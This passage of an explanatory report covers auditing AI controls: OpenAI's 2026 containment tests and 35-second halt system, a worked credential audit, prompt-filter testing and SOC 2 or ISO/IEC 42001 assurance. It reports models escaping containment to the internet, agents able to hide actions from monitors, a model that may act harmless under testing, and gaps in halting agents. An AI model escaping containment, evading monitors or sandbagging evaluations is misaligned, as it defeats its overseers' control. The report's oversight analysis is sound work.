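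OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

### What a safety case adds

OpenAI could explain the September pause clearly because it had written a safety case for the training run. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that training this model in this environment won't harm anyone outside the company. It then lists what has to be true for the claim to hold and gives evidence for each condition. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that its case depended on two assumptions: the model couldn't reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did detect the model's access this time.

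Because the safety case was written down, staff could see at once which part of the argument had failed and which other training runs depended on it. But writing down an assumption doesn't test it, so the gap in the network remained. The retailer's register has columns for evidence and test frequency, and a safety case needs both for each assumption. "No live internet access" should be listed with the date of the last attempt to reach the internet, the name of whoever made it, and an instruction to stop training if the next attempt succeeds.

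A safety case can also mislead. The people who write it usually want the project to go ahead, and a long argument with many references can hide one weak assumption. Someone outside the project should look for flaws in the safety case before a decision depends on it.

### The November measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the newer controls together. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group might not see every one.

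Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an offline copy of web material so that its agents can still learn to use the web. OpenAI plans to keep the internet cutoff until its safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what would justify it. Diario TI notes that some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor its experiments.

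The continual containment tests are meant to check those remaining connections. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the autumn pause, the attacking agents found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection. This shows that the tests can find real problems and that the July repairs had left many unfixed. OpenAI says it has since applied patches and tightened the network rules.

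OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to halt research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job needs an ID, and every job involving agents also needs an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. When a person or a monitor triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws the permission, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, all requests fail too.

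Like the retailer's halt, Control Room works without the cooperation of the job it stops. It should also help with the failure of the automatic stop in September. But the 35 seconds start when the order reaches Control Room. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone gave the order, and a faster switch doesn't shorten the discussion about whether to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running after the model loses permission, so a program that an agent had already started could carry on. OpenAI needs to test for this too.

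### Which of these measures outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked the account of the July incident more thoroughly than the controls introduced after it. CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate the main findings. Hugging Face found matching credentials and accounts in its own investigation, and the maker of the package service reproduced the flaws and validated the patches. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, separately examined the models' behaviour.

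METR and Redwood also tested some of OpenAI's internal defences in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In the containment tests, OpenAI is testing itself, but others can examine some of the evidence. The tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and its maintainers published a record of it and released new versions. This confirms that OpenAI's agents can find real flaws but gives little indication of how many they miss. CIOL found no independent results for the 35-second halt, and no figures for how often OpenAI has used it or how many halts were false alarms.

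An outside reviewer could test the halt in an afternoon by picking a running job without warning, asking the staff on duty to stop it, and timing how long they take to give the order and how long the model keeps producing output afterwards. The reviewer could then set off a realistic false alert at three in the morning and see whether anyone pauses the run within 30 minutes.

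## How does an internal audit find out whether a control works?

An internal audit checks both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would do its job if staff carried it out as written, so a rule that misses half the cases fails on design even if everyone follows it. Operating effectiveness is whether the control operated and worked throughout a stated period. A good rule that nobody follows fails this test. Timing one halt isn't enough to establish operating effectiveness, because it only shows how one shift did on one night.

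The most detailed public rules for this work come from financial auditing. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees the auditors of US public companies, covers the controls behind a company's accounts. A British retailer's internal auditors don't have to follow it, but most of its methods also suit AI controls, because approvals and removals of access leave the same kinds of records as payments do. In the example here, taken from the retailer's control register, software disables unused agent credentials within 24 hours. The figures are illustrative.

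### Choosing the control and fixing the claim

An audit team can't test everything, so it has to choose what to test. In the risk-based method that Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors score each risk by likelihood and impact, work out how the harm could happen, and list the controls meant to prevent it. They then spend the most time where the most risk remains after those controls. The sample plan for a frontier developer allots 100 audit days to the company's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to the filters that block harmful output, and 80 to incident response.

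Auditors usually examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three. The plan itself needs more frequent review, because it's easy to revise and risks change quickly. An audit plan written in the summer of 2025, for example, would have been out of date by the end of the year. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still directed its model closely, and by November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

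At the retailer, the £500 refund limit protects more money than the credential control, but staff already compare the bank record with the approvals every day. Nobody outside the identity team has ever examined the credential control, and the forgotten test copy of the refund agent showed that old credentials could go unnoticed. That past error is a good reason to examine the credential control more closely.

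The auditor next restates the claim so that a test could disprove it: from 1 April to 30 September 2026, no credential belonging to any of the retailer's agents, including test copies, worked more than 24 hours after it became unused. She keeps the retailer's definition of "unused", so the 24 hours start when the agent is retired or when 30 days pass without a login. Before testing, she gets the head of identity management to agree to this wording, because otherwise somebody is likely to argue afterwards that test copies were never meant to be included.

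### Would the control work as written?

The auditor assesses a control's design with a walkthrough, following one credential from its creation to its removal on the same screens the staff use. At each step, she asks the staff what they do and what happens when something goes wrong. The ATO, Australia's tax office, calls this the most common way to test a control's design.

The walkthrough reveals that the software starts its 24-hour clock when an engineer marks the agent as retired in the inventory, which may be days after the agent stops running. If the engineer switches off a test copy on Friday and updates the inventory the following Wednesday, the software removes the credential by Thursday and logs a success, even though the credential still existed at least five days after the copy was switched off.

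The auditor could report this straight away. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. She carries on because the board will want to know whether late entries happen once a year or once a week.

### Finding every occasion

The auditor needs a complete list of the occasions when the control should have operated. The easiest source is the software's log, which shows 398 removals in the six months. The number is high because engineers make a short-lived test copy of the agent, with its own credential, for most changes. But the log doesn't include any credential that the software missed. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, describes the same problem in accounts, where an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

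So she instead collects the records of every agent credential created in the identity software or in any system an agent can reach, and removes those that approved agents still use. That leaves 412 credentials. To test whether the list is complete, she picks some retired agents from the engineers' project notes and checks that their credentials appear on it.

One engineering team had created all 14 extra credentials directly in the account database, where the identity software could not detect them. Three still open the database. Staff had deleted the other 11 by hand, but nobody recorded when. Under the PCAOB standard, an item that an auditor can't test ordinarily counts as a failure, so the 11 deleted credentials are exceptions along with the three live ones. The auditor reports the three live ones that morning instead of waiting for the final report.

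### Four kinds of evidence

PCAOB ranks the ways to test a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Kind of evidence | For the credential control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Identity staff explain how removal works | They may describe what should happen, or what they believe happens |
| Observing | The auditor watches the software remove a credential | It covers one moment, and people take more care when someone is watching |
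| Inspecting records | The auditor compares retirement times with removal times | The records may leave out failures or start the clock late |
| Repeating the control | The auditor retires a test agent of her own without warning, then tries its credential 24 hours later | It covers only the cases she tries |

Asking people whether a control works is never enough by itself, but it is still worth doing because auditors often learn in conversation that a second set of credentials exists.

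Companies often send auditors screenshots, which are weak evidence. A screenshot of the setting "disable after 24 hours" shows one screen at one moment, chosen by someone whose work is being audited. It may come from the test system, or the person may have switched the setting on five minutes earlier. Even a genuine screenshot doesn't show that the software acted on the setting. The PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and originals as more reliable than copies. With read-only access, the auditor can export the settings, their change history and the removal log herself.

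A file from outside the company also needs checking if the company has handled it. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) requires auditors to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that would prevent changes. If the retailer's payments team emails a spreadsheet "from the bank", an internal auditor should make similar checks or get the file directly from the bank.

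### How many checks are enough?

An auditor doesn't need to sample when a computer can do the test. The auditor's script compares all 398 logged removals with the inventory and finds that every one took place within 24 hours of the inventory entry. The script can't determine when each agent really stopped, so someone has to read the engineers' tickets and messages, which takes about 20 minutes per credential. Reading them all would take about 133 hours, so she needs a sample for this part.

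If a control's true failure rate is p, one random check finds no failure with probability 1 − p, and n checks find none with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs enough checks that a clean result would have at most a 5 percent chance if the rate were p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

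| Random checks, all clean | What they rule out with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | Failure rates above about 11 percent |
| 59 | Failure rates above 5 percent |
| 299 | Failure rates above 1 percent |

If one removal in ten were late, 25 random checks would still all come out clean about 7 percent of the time. When every check is clean, an auditor can divide three by the number of checks to get a rough upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. For 25 checks, that limit is 12 percent.

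PCAOB gives nearly the same figure in its own example, where 60 checks without a failure support a limit of 5 percent. Two or more failures would not support that limit, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 percent. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain two failures or fewer about 42 percent of the time, so finding two is little evidence that the true rate is lower.

The arithmetic works only if she picks at random from a complete list that covers the whole period. She may also want to examine some suspicious cases, such as credentials that could make payments. That is sensible, but she has to report those separately, because hand-picked cases give no estimate for the rest. (The formula also assumes a very large population. With only 398 removals it is slightly cautious.)

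She draws 59. In four cases the engineer updated the inventory late, and the credential stayed live for two to six days after its agent stopped. Four in 59 is 6.8 percent, and at that rate about 27 of the 398 would be late removals. With so few failures the estimate is rough, and the true rate could be from about 2 to 16 percent.

### From exceptions to the board

The auditor writes up each exception with the credential, the dates, what it gave access to and whether anyone used it. According to the login records, nobody used the four late credentials during the extra days they stayed active. One of the three live database credentials gave read access to every customer's address.

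The PCAOB doesn't require a control to work every time for an auditor to call it effective. Occasionally removing a credential late might be tolerable if it opens nothing important. But the retailer claimed that no credential remained past the limit. The late removals make that claim false, and the board can decide separately how much they matter.

She then looks for causes. Entries were late because the inventory depends on engineers remembering to update it. Engineers made their own database credentials because they needed them in ten minutes and the identity team took two days to issue one. Reminding engineers to follow the rules would probably work for only about a month.

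Management agrees to three changes, each with an owner and a date. The command that shuts down an agent will also disable its credential, the database will reject any credential that the identity software did not issue, and the identity team will issue test credentials within ten minutes. Without the last change, the engineers would soon look for another workaround. The auditor can recommend remedies but, to stay independent, should leave their design to the people who run the systems.

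Gomez and colleagues lay out a finding in a similar way, with a risk rating, the impact, a recommendation, management's response and an owner. In their example, a company's ordinary deletion rule wiped the incident logs before investigators could use them.

The retest can't start the next day. The retailer has in effect built a new control, and the old results are little help in judging it. About 70 credentials fall out of use each month, so it takes nearly a month to collect the 59 cases she needs to rule out a failure rate above 5 percent, and more than four months to collect 299.

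In her one-page report to the board, the auditor concludes that the claim was false. Fourteen of 412 credentials escaped the control, about 27 more probably stayed live too long, and staff have now disabled the three that still worked. She also lists any remedy that management refused or has not finished on time, and what she did not examine, such as credentials that suppliers' agents hold. If a team had denied her access to its logs, she would have to say so and offer only limited assurance, which is a weaker conclusion.

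### Testing a filter that sometimes fails

The credential control should work every time. Many AI safeguards can't meet that standard, and their makers claim only a success rate. Suppose the supplier of the retailer's prompt filter says it stops 99 percent of prohibited requests, such as attempts to get another customer's address. The auditor sends the filter 1,000 prohibited requests, drawn at random from a much larger collection, and 18 get through.

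The measured failure rate is 1.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.1 to 2.8 percent. The claimed maximum of 1 percent is below the whole interval, so she rejects the claim. If the filter did stop 99 percent, it would let 18 or more through in less than 2 percent of tests this size.

If ten requests had got through, the result would have been harder to use. It would have matched the claim exactly, but a somewhat worse filter might also have let ten through. A test of 1,000 requests supports the claim with 95 percent confidence only if no more than four get through. Suppliers who quote a rate should therefore also say how many requests they tested.

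The auditor can't take the prohibited test requests from the filter's log of what it blocked, because that log leaves out everything the filter missed. The auditor should also send ordinary questions and count how many the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score on the prohibited requests.

She should read the 18 failures as well as count them. If 15 of them were in Polish, and the sample had only 20 Polish requests, the filter would be failing 75 percent of the time in Polish and about 0.3 percent of the time in everything else. The overall failure rate of 1.8 percent would be correct, but it would be far below the rate for Polish requests and well above the rate for the rest.

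An attacker would need only one of those Polish requests, so a random sample can't set a limit on what a determined attacker can achieve. The sample estimates how often the filter fails on a particular mix of requests, and attackers choose their own mix. They can also keep trying. If a filter stopped 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers should do better, since they learn from each refusal and can reuse or share wording that works.

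Finding such wording takes a separate test, in which skilled people try to get past the filter. The auditor should report how much effort it took, for example that two testers found a reliable method in six hours. If they find nothing in a week, that result applies only to those testers and that week, and she shouldn't turn it into a percentage. It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually succeed and to test what happens next. At the retailer, the account system should still refuse to show a tricked agent any account except the logged-in customer's.

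These results, like those from any test of a supplier's model, hold only for the version the auditor tested. A change to the filter, or even an edit to the agent's standing instructions, can cause more or fewer requests to get through. Rerunning 1,000 requests takes little effort once a script sends them. But if the supplier gets hold of the requests, its engineers can tune the filter to pass the test, so the auditor should keep part of the collection secret and replace some of it each time.

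### Continuous testing and AI in audit work

A script that tests every credential twice a year can run every night instead. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing and think it best suits logging, access control and similar systems. It catches problems sooner and spares staff repeated requests for evidence. But it is expensive to build, needs skills that many audit teams lack, and gathers sensitive data in one more place. The testing software also needs oversight.

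In the retailer's example, a nightly script that read only the identity software's log would have reported success for six months. The auditor can test the script by deliberately leaving an old credential in place and checking whether anyone gets an alert. If the identity team takes over the script, as it probably should, the script becomes part of the control, and internal audit has to examine it like any other part.

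Auditors have also begun to use AI. The IIA surveyed 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America in late 2025. Thirty-five percent reported extensive use of AI in planning and the same share in writing reports, but only 19 percent in fieldwork, where auditors do the testing. Eighty-three percent expected to use more AI within a year. These figures don't show whether auditors who use AI find more problems.

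IIA Netherlands wants audit departments to adopt AI now, to work more efficiently and analyse more deeply. The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* provides ready-made prompts but leaves auditors responsible for using the tools within their organisation's rules.

A model could usefully do the slow job in the credential audit, reading the tickets for all 398 removals and extracting the time when each agent stopped. The auditor would then check a random sample of 59 of the model's answers against the tickets. If all 59 are correct, she can rule out an error rate above 5 percent, and she has covered every removal in about the same 20 hours. As with AI reviewers, the model should not be the one that runs the refund agent.

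### Auditing AI from inside its developer

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), an early plan for auditing AI in-house, served a different purpose, which was to check before launch whether a product was consistent with the company's own ethical principles. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, and accepted that the process would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

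"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" describes an internal audit with five stages. In scoping, auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. In mapping, they identify the people and systems involved and start a list of ways the product could fail. They then collect documents, such as descriptions of the training data, and note what is missing. Next they test the product, including with inputs designed to provoke the failures on the list. In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers compare the results with the organisation's principles and agree on what to fix.

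The team worked through two hypothetical products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, which could exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. Suggested remedies include more varied training data and leaving the smile trigger off unless the user opts in. The other was a tool to screen for child abuse. An error in that tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger, and the audit might lead to cancelling the project.

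The credential audit uses much of this, especially the list of failures and the search for missing documents. But Raji and colleagues were auditing a product before launch, so they did not check whether a control had worked every day for six months. They also did not require a separate department that reports to the board.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for an internal audit department in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He starts with the board's outside directors, who work part-time and learn about risks mainly from executives. Those executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

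Schuett thinks internal auditors could find weak practices, starting with the company's tests of its own models. Those tests might leave out a dangerous capability or fail to predict how a model behaves outside the laboratory. The results could be misleading too, because the people running the tests may want to launch the model, or because a capable model might act harmless while being tested. Auditors could also observe how the company makes decisions, to see whether it takes its safety framework seriously or follows it only as a formality.

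The directors would then have a source of information independent of management. Schuett cites the cautionary example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information from them. He admits it is hard to say whether internal audit would have changed anything. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors without going through the managers they were worried about, and without sending sensitive material outside the company.

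He acknowledges that an audit could have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent testing it, though he thinks the delay might have been in the interest of both the developer and society. He also warns that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he recommends hiring from both professions and training each in the other's work. When he wrote, no audit methods for frontier AI existed. He cites research from other industries that links internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

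Gomez and colleagues fill in some of the missing method with sample tests. An auditor could check that the released model has the same digital fingerprint as the one that passed the safety tests. She could look for launches that went ahead while a documented safety concern was still open. She could also ask for a case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If there has never been one, she would need to look further, because every model may have been safe enough or the framework may have no effect.

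The auditor needs more than policies and organisation charts for these tests. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented risk registers and procedures but had not fixed a known flaw. They suggest that auditors examine the most sensitive material, such as model weights, in a computer environment that no data can leave. They also favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

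In 2026, an internal auditor could have found Anthropic's open connection in minutes, but only if her plan covered test environments that an outside firm had built. Anthropic's own security work had left those environments out, and an audit plan based on the same list of risks could easily have done the same. Nobody knew about the flaws behind OpenAI's July escape, so an ordinary audit would probably have missed them, but it might well have found that nobody was running the company's monitors on the tests involved.

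### Where internal audit stops

Internal auditors depend on management even when they report to the board. Managers answer the auditors' questions, run the systems that hold the evidence, and fix the problems the audit finds. At a frontier developer in a hurry to launch, they can also press for a quick audit. The board can insist on access and a sufficient budget, but only if the head of audit complains and the directors are willing to back the auditors against management.

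For most deployers, the shortage of expertise is harder to fix. The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) covers the governance, management and auditing of AI, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announces practical tools to go with it. The IIA also offers courses on prompts and on using AI in assurance work. These resources should be enough for an auditor testing credentials or refund approvals. They won't teach her to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do, and the people who can judge that mostly work for the developers, often on the teams she would be auditing.

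Finally, hardly anyone outside the company reads the report. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. A retailer can truthfully tell its customers that internal audit has tested its AI controls, whether the auditor found nothing wrong or found three live credentials to the customer database. Customers can't tell which unless the retailer shows them the report, and it has good reasons not to, because the report describes exactly where its defences were weak.

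## What does a certificate or SOC 2 report prove about an AI system?

A supplier that won't show customers its internal audit report can pay an outside firm for a document it can show them. The maker of the retailer's prompt filter might have a certificate for its AI management system and a clean SOC 2 report on its controls. Both could be accurate even though the auditor found that the filter let 18 of 1,000 prohibited requests through, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI and the SOC 2 report covers controls such as who can change the filter. Someone has to test the filter to learn how often it fails.

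| Document | What the outsider examines | What the buyer receives | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation sets policy, assesses risks and corrects mistakes | A short certificate stating the scope and expiry date | Whether a particular model is easy to trick |
| Attestation report, such as SOC 2 | Controls over a named system | An accountant's opinion and a description of the system, often with test results | Whether those controls deal with the risks of AI |
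| Technical test of a product | How one version behaves under attack or in normal use | Success and failure rates, or a list of attacks that worked | How the next version will behave, and who can change it |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an "AI management system", which is a set of policies, roles and routines. It sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving such a system (IEC, 2023). ISO says the standard suits any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so both the retailer and its suppliers could apply for a certificate. European buyers may also see it called EN ISO/IEC 42001, since CEN's *Information technology* (2026) adopts the 2023 text as a European standard.

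The organisation first decides which activities the system covers. It then writes a policy, assesses the risks and the effects on people, chooses controls, and checks whether they work through internal audits and management reviews. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the records the organisation should expect to keep, including the risk assessment, evidence of staff competence, event logs and internal audit reports.

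The most useful of these records for a buyer is the statement of applicability. It lists which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex the organisation uses and gives its reasons for leaving out the rest. A company that only rents models could sensibly leave out some controls on training data. If the filter's maker trained its own model and left out the same controls, the retailer should ask why. Buyers usually have to request the statement, because the certificate rarely includes it.

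Under the standard, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it applies them. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a filter or a minimum strength for a model's defences.

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. DQS, which is one of these bodies, describes the certification process as an independent two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors mostly review documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and examine records to check whether people follow the management system. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Auditors don't monitor the company between visits, and each surveillance audit usually covers only part of the management system.

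ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certification bodies. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such bodies, including what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check that certification bodies follow the rules. A buyer should look for an accreditation body's mark on the certificate, because unaccredited consultancies can issue certificates too.

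### SOC 2, Type 1 and Type 2

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the SOC 2 criteria, and licensed accountants examine companies against them. SOC reports assure a service company's customers that its controls over their data are suitably designed and operating effectively (Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others. The criteria are broad aims, such as restricting access to authorised people. The company writes its own controls to meet them, so two clean reports can describe very different protection.

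A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For the retailer's agent credentials, a Type 1 examination on 30 September might have revealed that the software started its 24-hour clock late, but the auditor would not have sampled six months of removals to see how often this happened.

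The report opens with the auditor's opinion. An unqualified opinion means the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they did except for the problems the auditor describes. An adverse opinion means they did not, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. A report with an unqualified opinion can still list exceptions, because a few failures may not prevent the controls as a whole from meeting the criteria. Buyers who read only the opinion miss these exceptions, which are often the most useful part of the report.

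SOC 2 reports contain sensitive details, so companies usually give them only to customers and serious prospects who agree to keep them confidential. A SOC 2 badge on a website doesn't show which type of report the company has, what the report covers or what opinion the auditor gave.

### How much AI does a SOC 2 report cover?

*AI Accuracy*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, argues that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not built to validate an AI system's accuracy or check it for bias. Sensiba has a commercial interest in this argument because it offers an alternative, the "agreed-upon procedures" report. The client and the accountant agree on specific tests, and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion. The buyer then has to judge whether the client and accountant chose the right tests.

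The AICPA is trying to close some of the gap by updating the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that a draft published in October adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and training data management. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. A company that waits until the new criteria are mandatory and then has a full year examined might not have a report under them until 2029.

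Even then, a buyer can't assume that an auditor tried to trick the model. Points of focus are matters to consider when deciding whether a company meets a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, which covers the AICPA's existing guide, explains that a company doesn't need a control for every one. When the AICPA last updated the documents, in 2022, it changed the points of focus and guidance but not the criteria, according to EY (2022). The new draft also reorganises the criteria and adds requirements. But unless the final version changes how points of focus work, a company could meet the criteria without any test of prompt manipulation.

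### AIUC-1 and the AICPA's joint offering

AIUC-1 does include such tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also offers insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), AIUC-1 covers individual agents, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers governance across an organisation. An outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC then decides whether to issue a certificate. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised for the scheme, says testing continues every quarter.

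Quarterly testing suits agents better than an annual visit, but a supplier that updates its model every month could still release two new versions to customers between tests. The company also chooses which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A certificate for a supplier's own help-desk agent is therefore no evidence about the refund agent that the retailer built on the same model.

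AIUC's many roles are a weakness. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also helps applicants prepare. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process, usually taking four to eight weeks, in which AIUC's team looks for gaps and then works with the company to fix them. ISO's general rules forbid a certifier from consulting on the management system it certifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny when it has helped design the controls it reviews. She runs Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits, but it is fair to apply her test to AIUC. Having a separate firm collect the audit evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Insurance could also help if AIUC itself loses money when a certified agent causes damage.

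On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, including the quarterly tests. The pairing makes sense because the two reviews can check different risks. For the refund agent, the SOC 2 auditor could check that only authorised engineers can change its permissions, and AIUC could check whether a customer can get it to reveal someone else's address. The certification is still in a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027 according to the *Journal of Accountancy*, so few buyers will have a report to read yet.

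Buyers can look up some suppliers in STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. Its AI version, STAR for AI, uses the Alliance's AI controls matrix. Some STAR entries are a supplier's own answers to a questionnaire and others are based on an outside audit, so buyers should check which kind they are reading. The registry also lists companies with AIUC-1 certificates, but because the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, the listing adds little independent support to the certificate.

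### Reading a report on the prompt filter

Suppose the filter's maker sends the retailer a 90-page SOC 2 Type 2 report in December 2026. The auditor's opinion is unqualified, and a purchasing manager is ready to file it and renew the contract, but the AI security lead first reads the rest of the report.

She first checks that the firm that signed the report has a licence and takes part in peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work. *Journal of Accountancy* warns of technology vendors promising "fast and easy" SOC reports, and the AICPA says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into allegations about one compliance vendor.

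According to the system description, the report's scope is the service that checks typed messages. The retailer also uses an add-on, launched by the supplier in May, that checks documents customers upload. The report doesn't mention it. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The purchasing manager had made this mistake because the supplier's name is on the front of the report and the retailer buys both products from that supplier.

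The period ran from 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, so the evidence is at least eight months old. The supplier replaced the filter's model in June. It offers a "bridge letter" stating that its controls have not changed materially since March. The letter is useful, but the supplier wrote it and no auditor has tested its claim.

The filter runs on a cloud company's computers and sends doubtful messages to another company's language model to check. The report leaves out both companies' controls, which is called the carve-out method. So some customer messages go to a company that this auditor did not examine. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to evaluate the whole AI supply chain, including the companies their supplier relies on. The lead asks for the language-model company's own report and its rules on keeping messages.

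She finds one exception. Of the 25 former supplier employees the auditor checked, two still had working accounts after the deadline. That is 8 percent, but with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 1 to 26 percent. The supplier says it has automated the removals, but the auditor has not tested this, so the lead asks for evidence that the new process works. She also asks whether the two former employees could have read the retailer's messages, which matters more than the percentage.

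The report then lists duties the supplier leaves to its customers, called complementary user entity controls. The supplier assumes that each customer will protect its access keys, remove former staff's access and act on alerts. At the retailer, the filter has been emailing alerts to an address that nobody reads. The supplier's controls could all be working while the retailer ignored every warning. The lead adds a row to the control register and assigns that row to the head of customer systems.

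Finally, she looks for any test of the filter itself. The auditor "inspected" tickets for 25 changes to the filter and found an approval for each. That is reasonable evidence that the supplier controls changes, but it doesn't show whether the changes made the filter better or worse. None of the tests in the report involved sending the filter a prohibited request. So the retailer can use the report as evidence about access and changes, but it still needs to send its own 1,000 requests to judge whether the filter stops 99 percent of them.

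An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much shorter than a SOC 2 report. The lead would check the scope, the expiry date and the accreditation mark, then ask for the statement of applicability and the result of the latest surveillance audit. If the supplier refuses to provide them, she knows only that an auditor found its management system met the standard within the stated scope.

### Anthropic's certificates

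Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic also offers customers SOC 2 reports. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the auditors who issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, came out six months after Anthropic's certificate, so Schellman's auditors could not have been following the published version.

The certificate did not prevent the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the first a year after the announcement. But the incidents don't prove that Schellman was wrong to issue it, because an organisation can meet the standard and still make a serious mistake. An auditor who reviewed how Anthropic assessed its risks and managed its suppliers would not normally have tried to reach the internet from each test machine.

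A buyer can't tell from the announcement alone whether the scope included test environments built by an outside firm, so they should ask. A SOC 2 report on Anthropic's commercial service would probably not cover those environments, since its main purpose is to reassure customers about the systems that handle their data.

A certificate or SOC 2 report can support a retailer's decision to trust Anthropic with customers' messages, provided the report covers the Claude service the retailer uses and any exceptions are acceptable. It doesn't show that Claude will resist prompt injection or stay within its instructions.

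The management-system audit should be more useful after an incident than before it. At the next surveillance visit, an auditor can ask how Anthropic found the cause, whether it looked for the same fault elsewhere, and how it knows the fix works.

### Is a well-run process enough?

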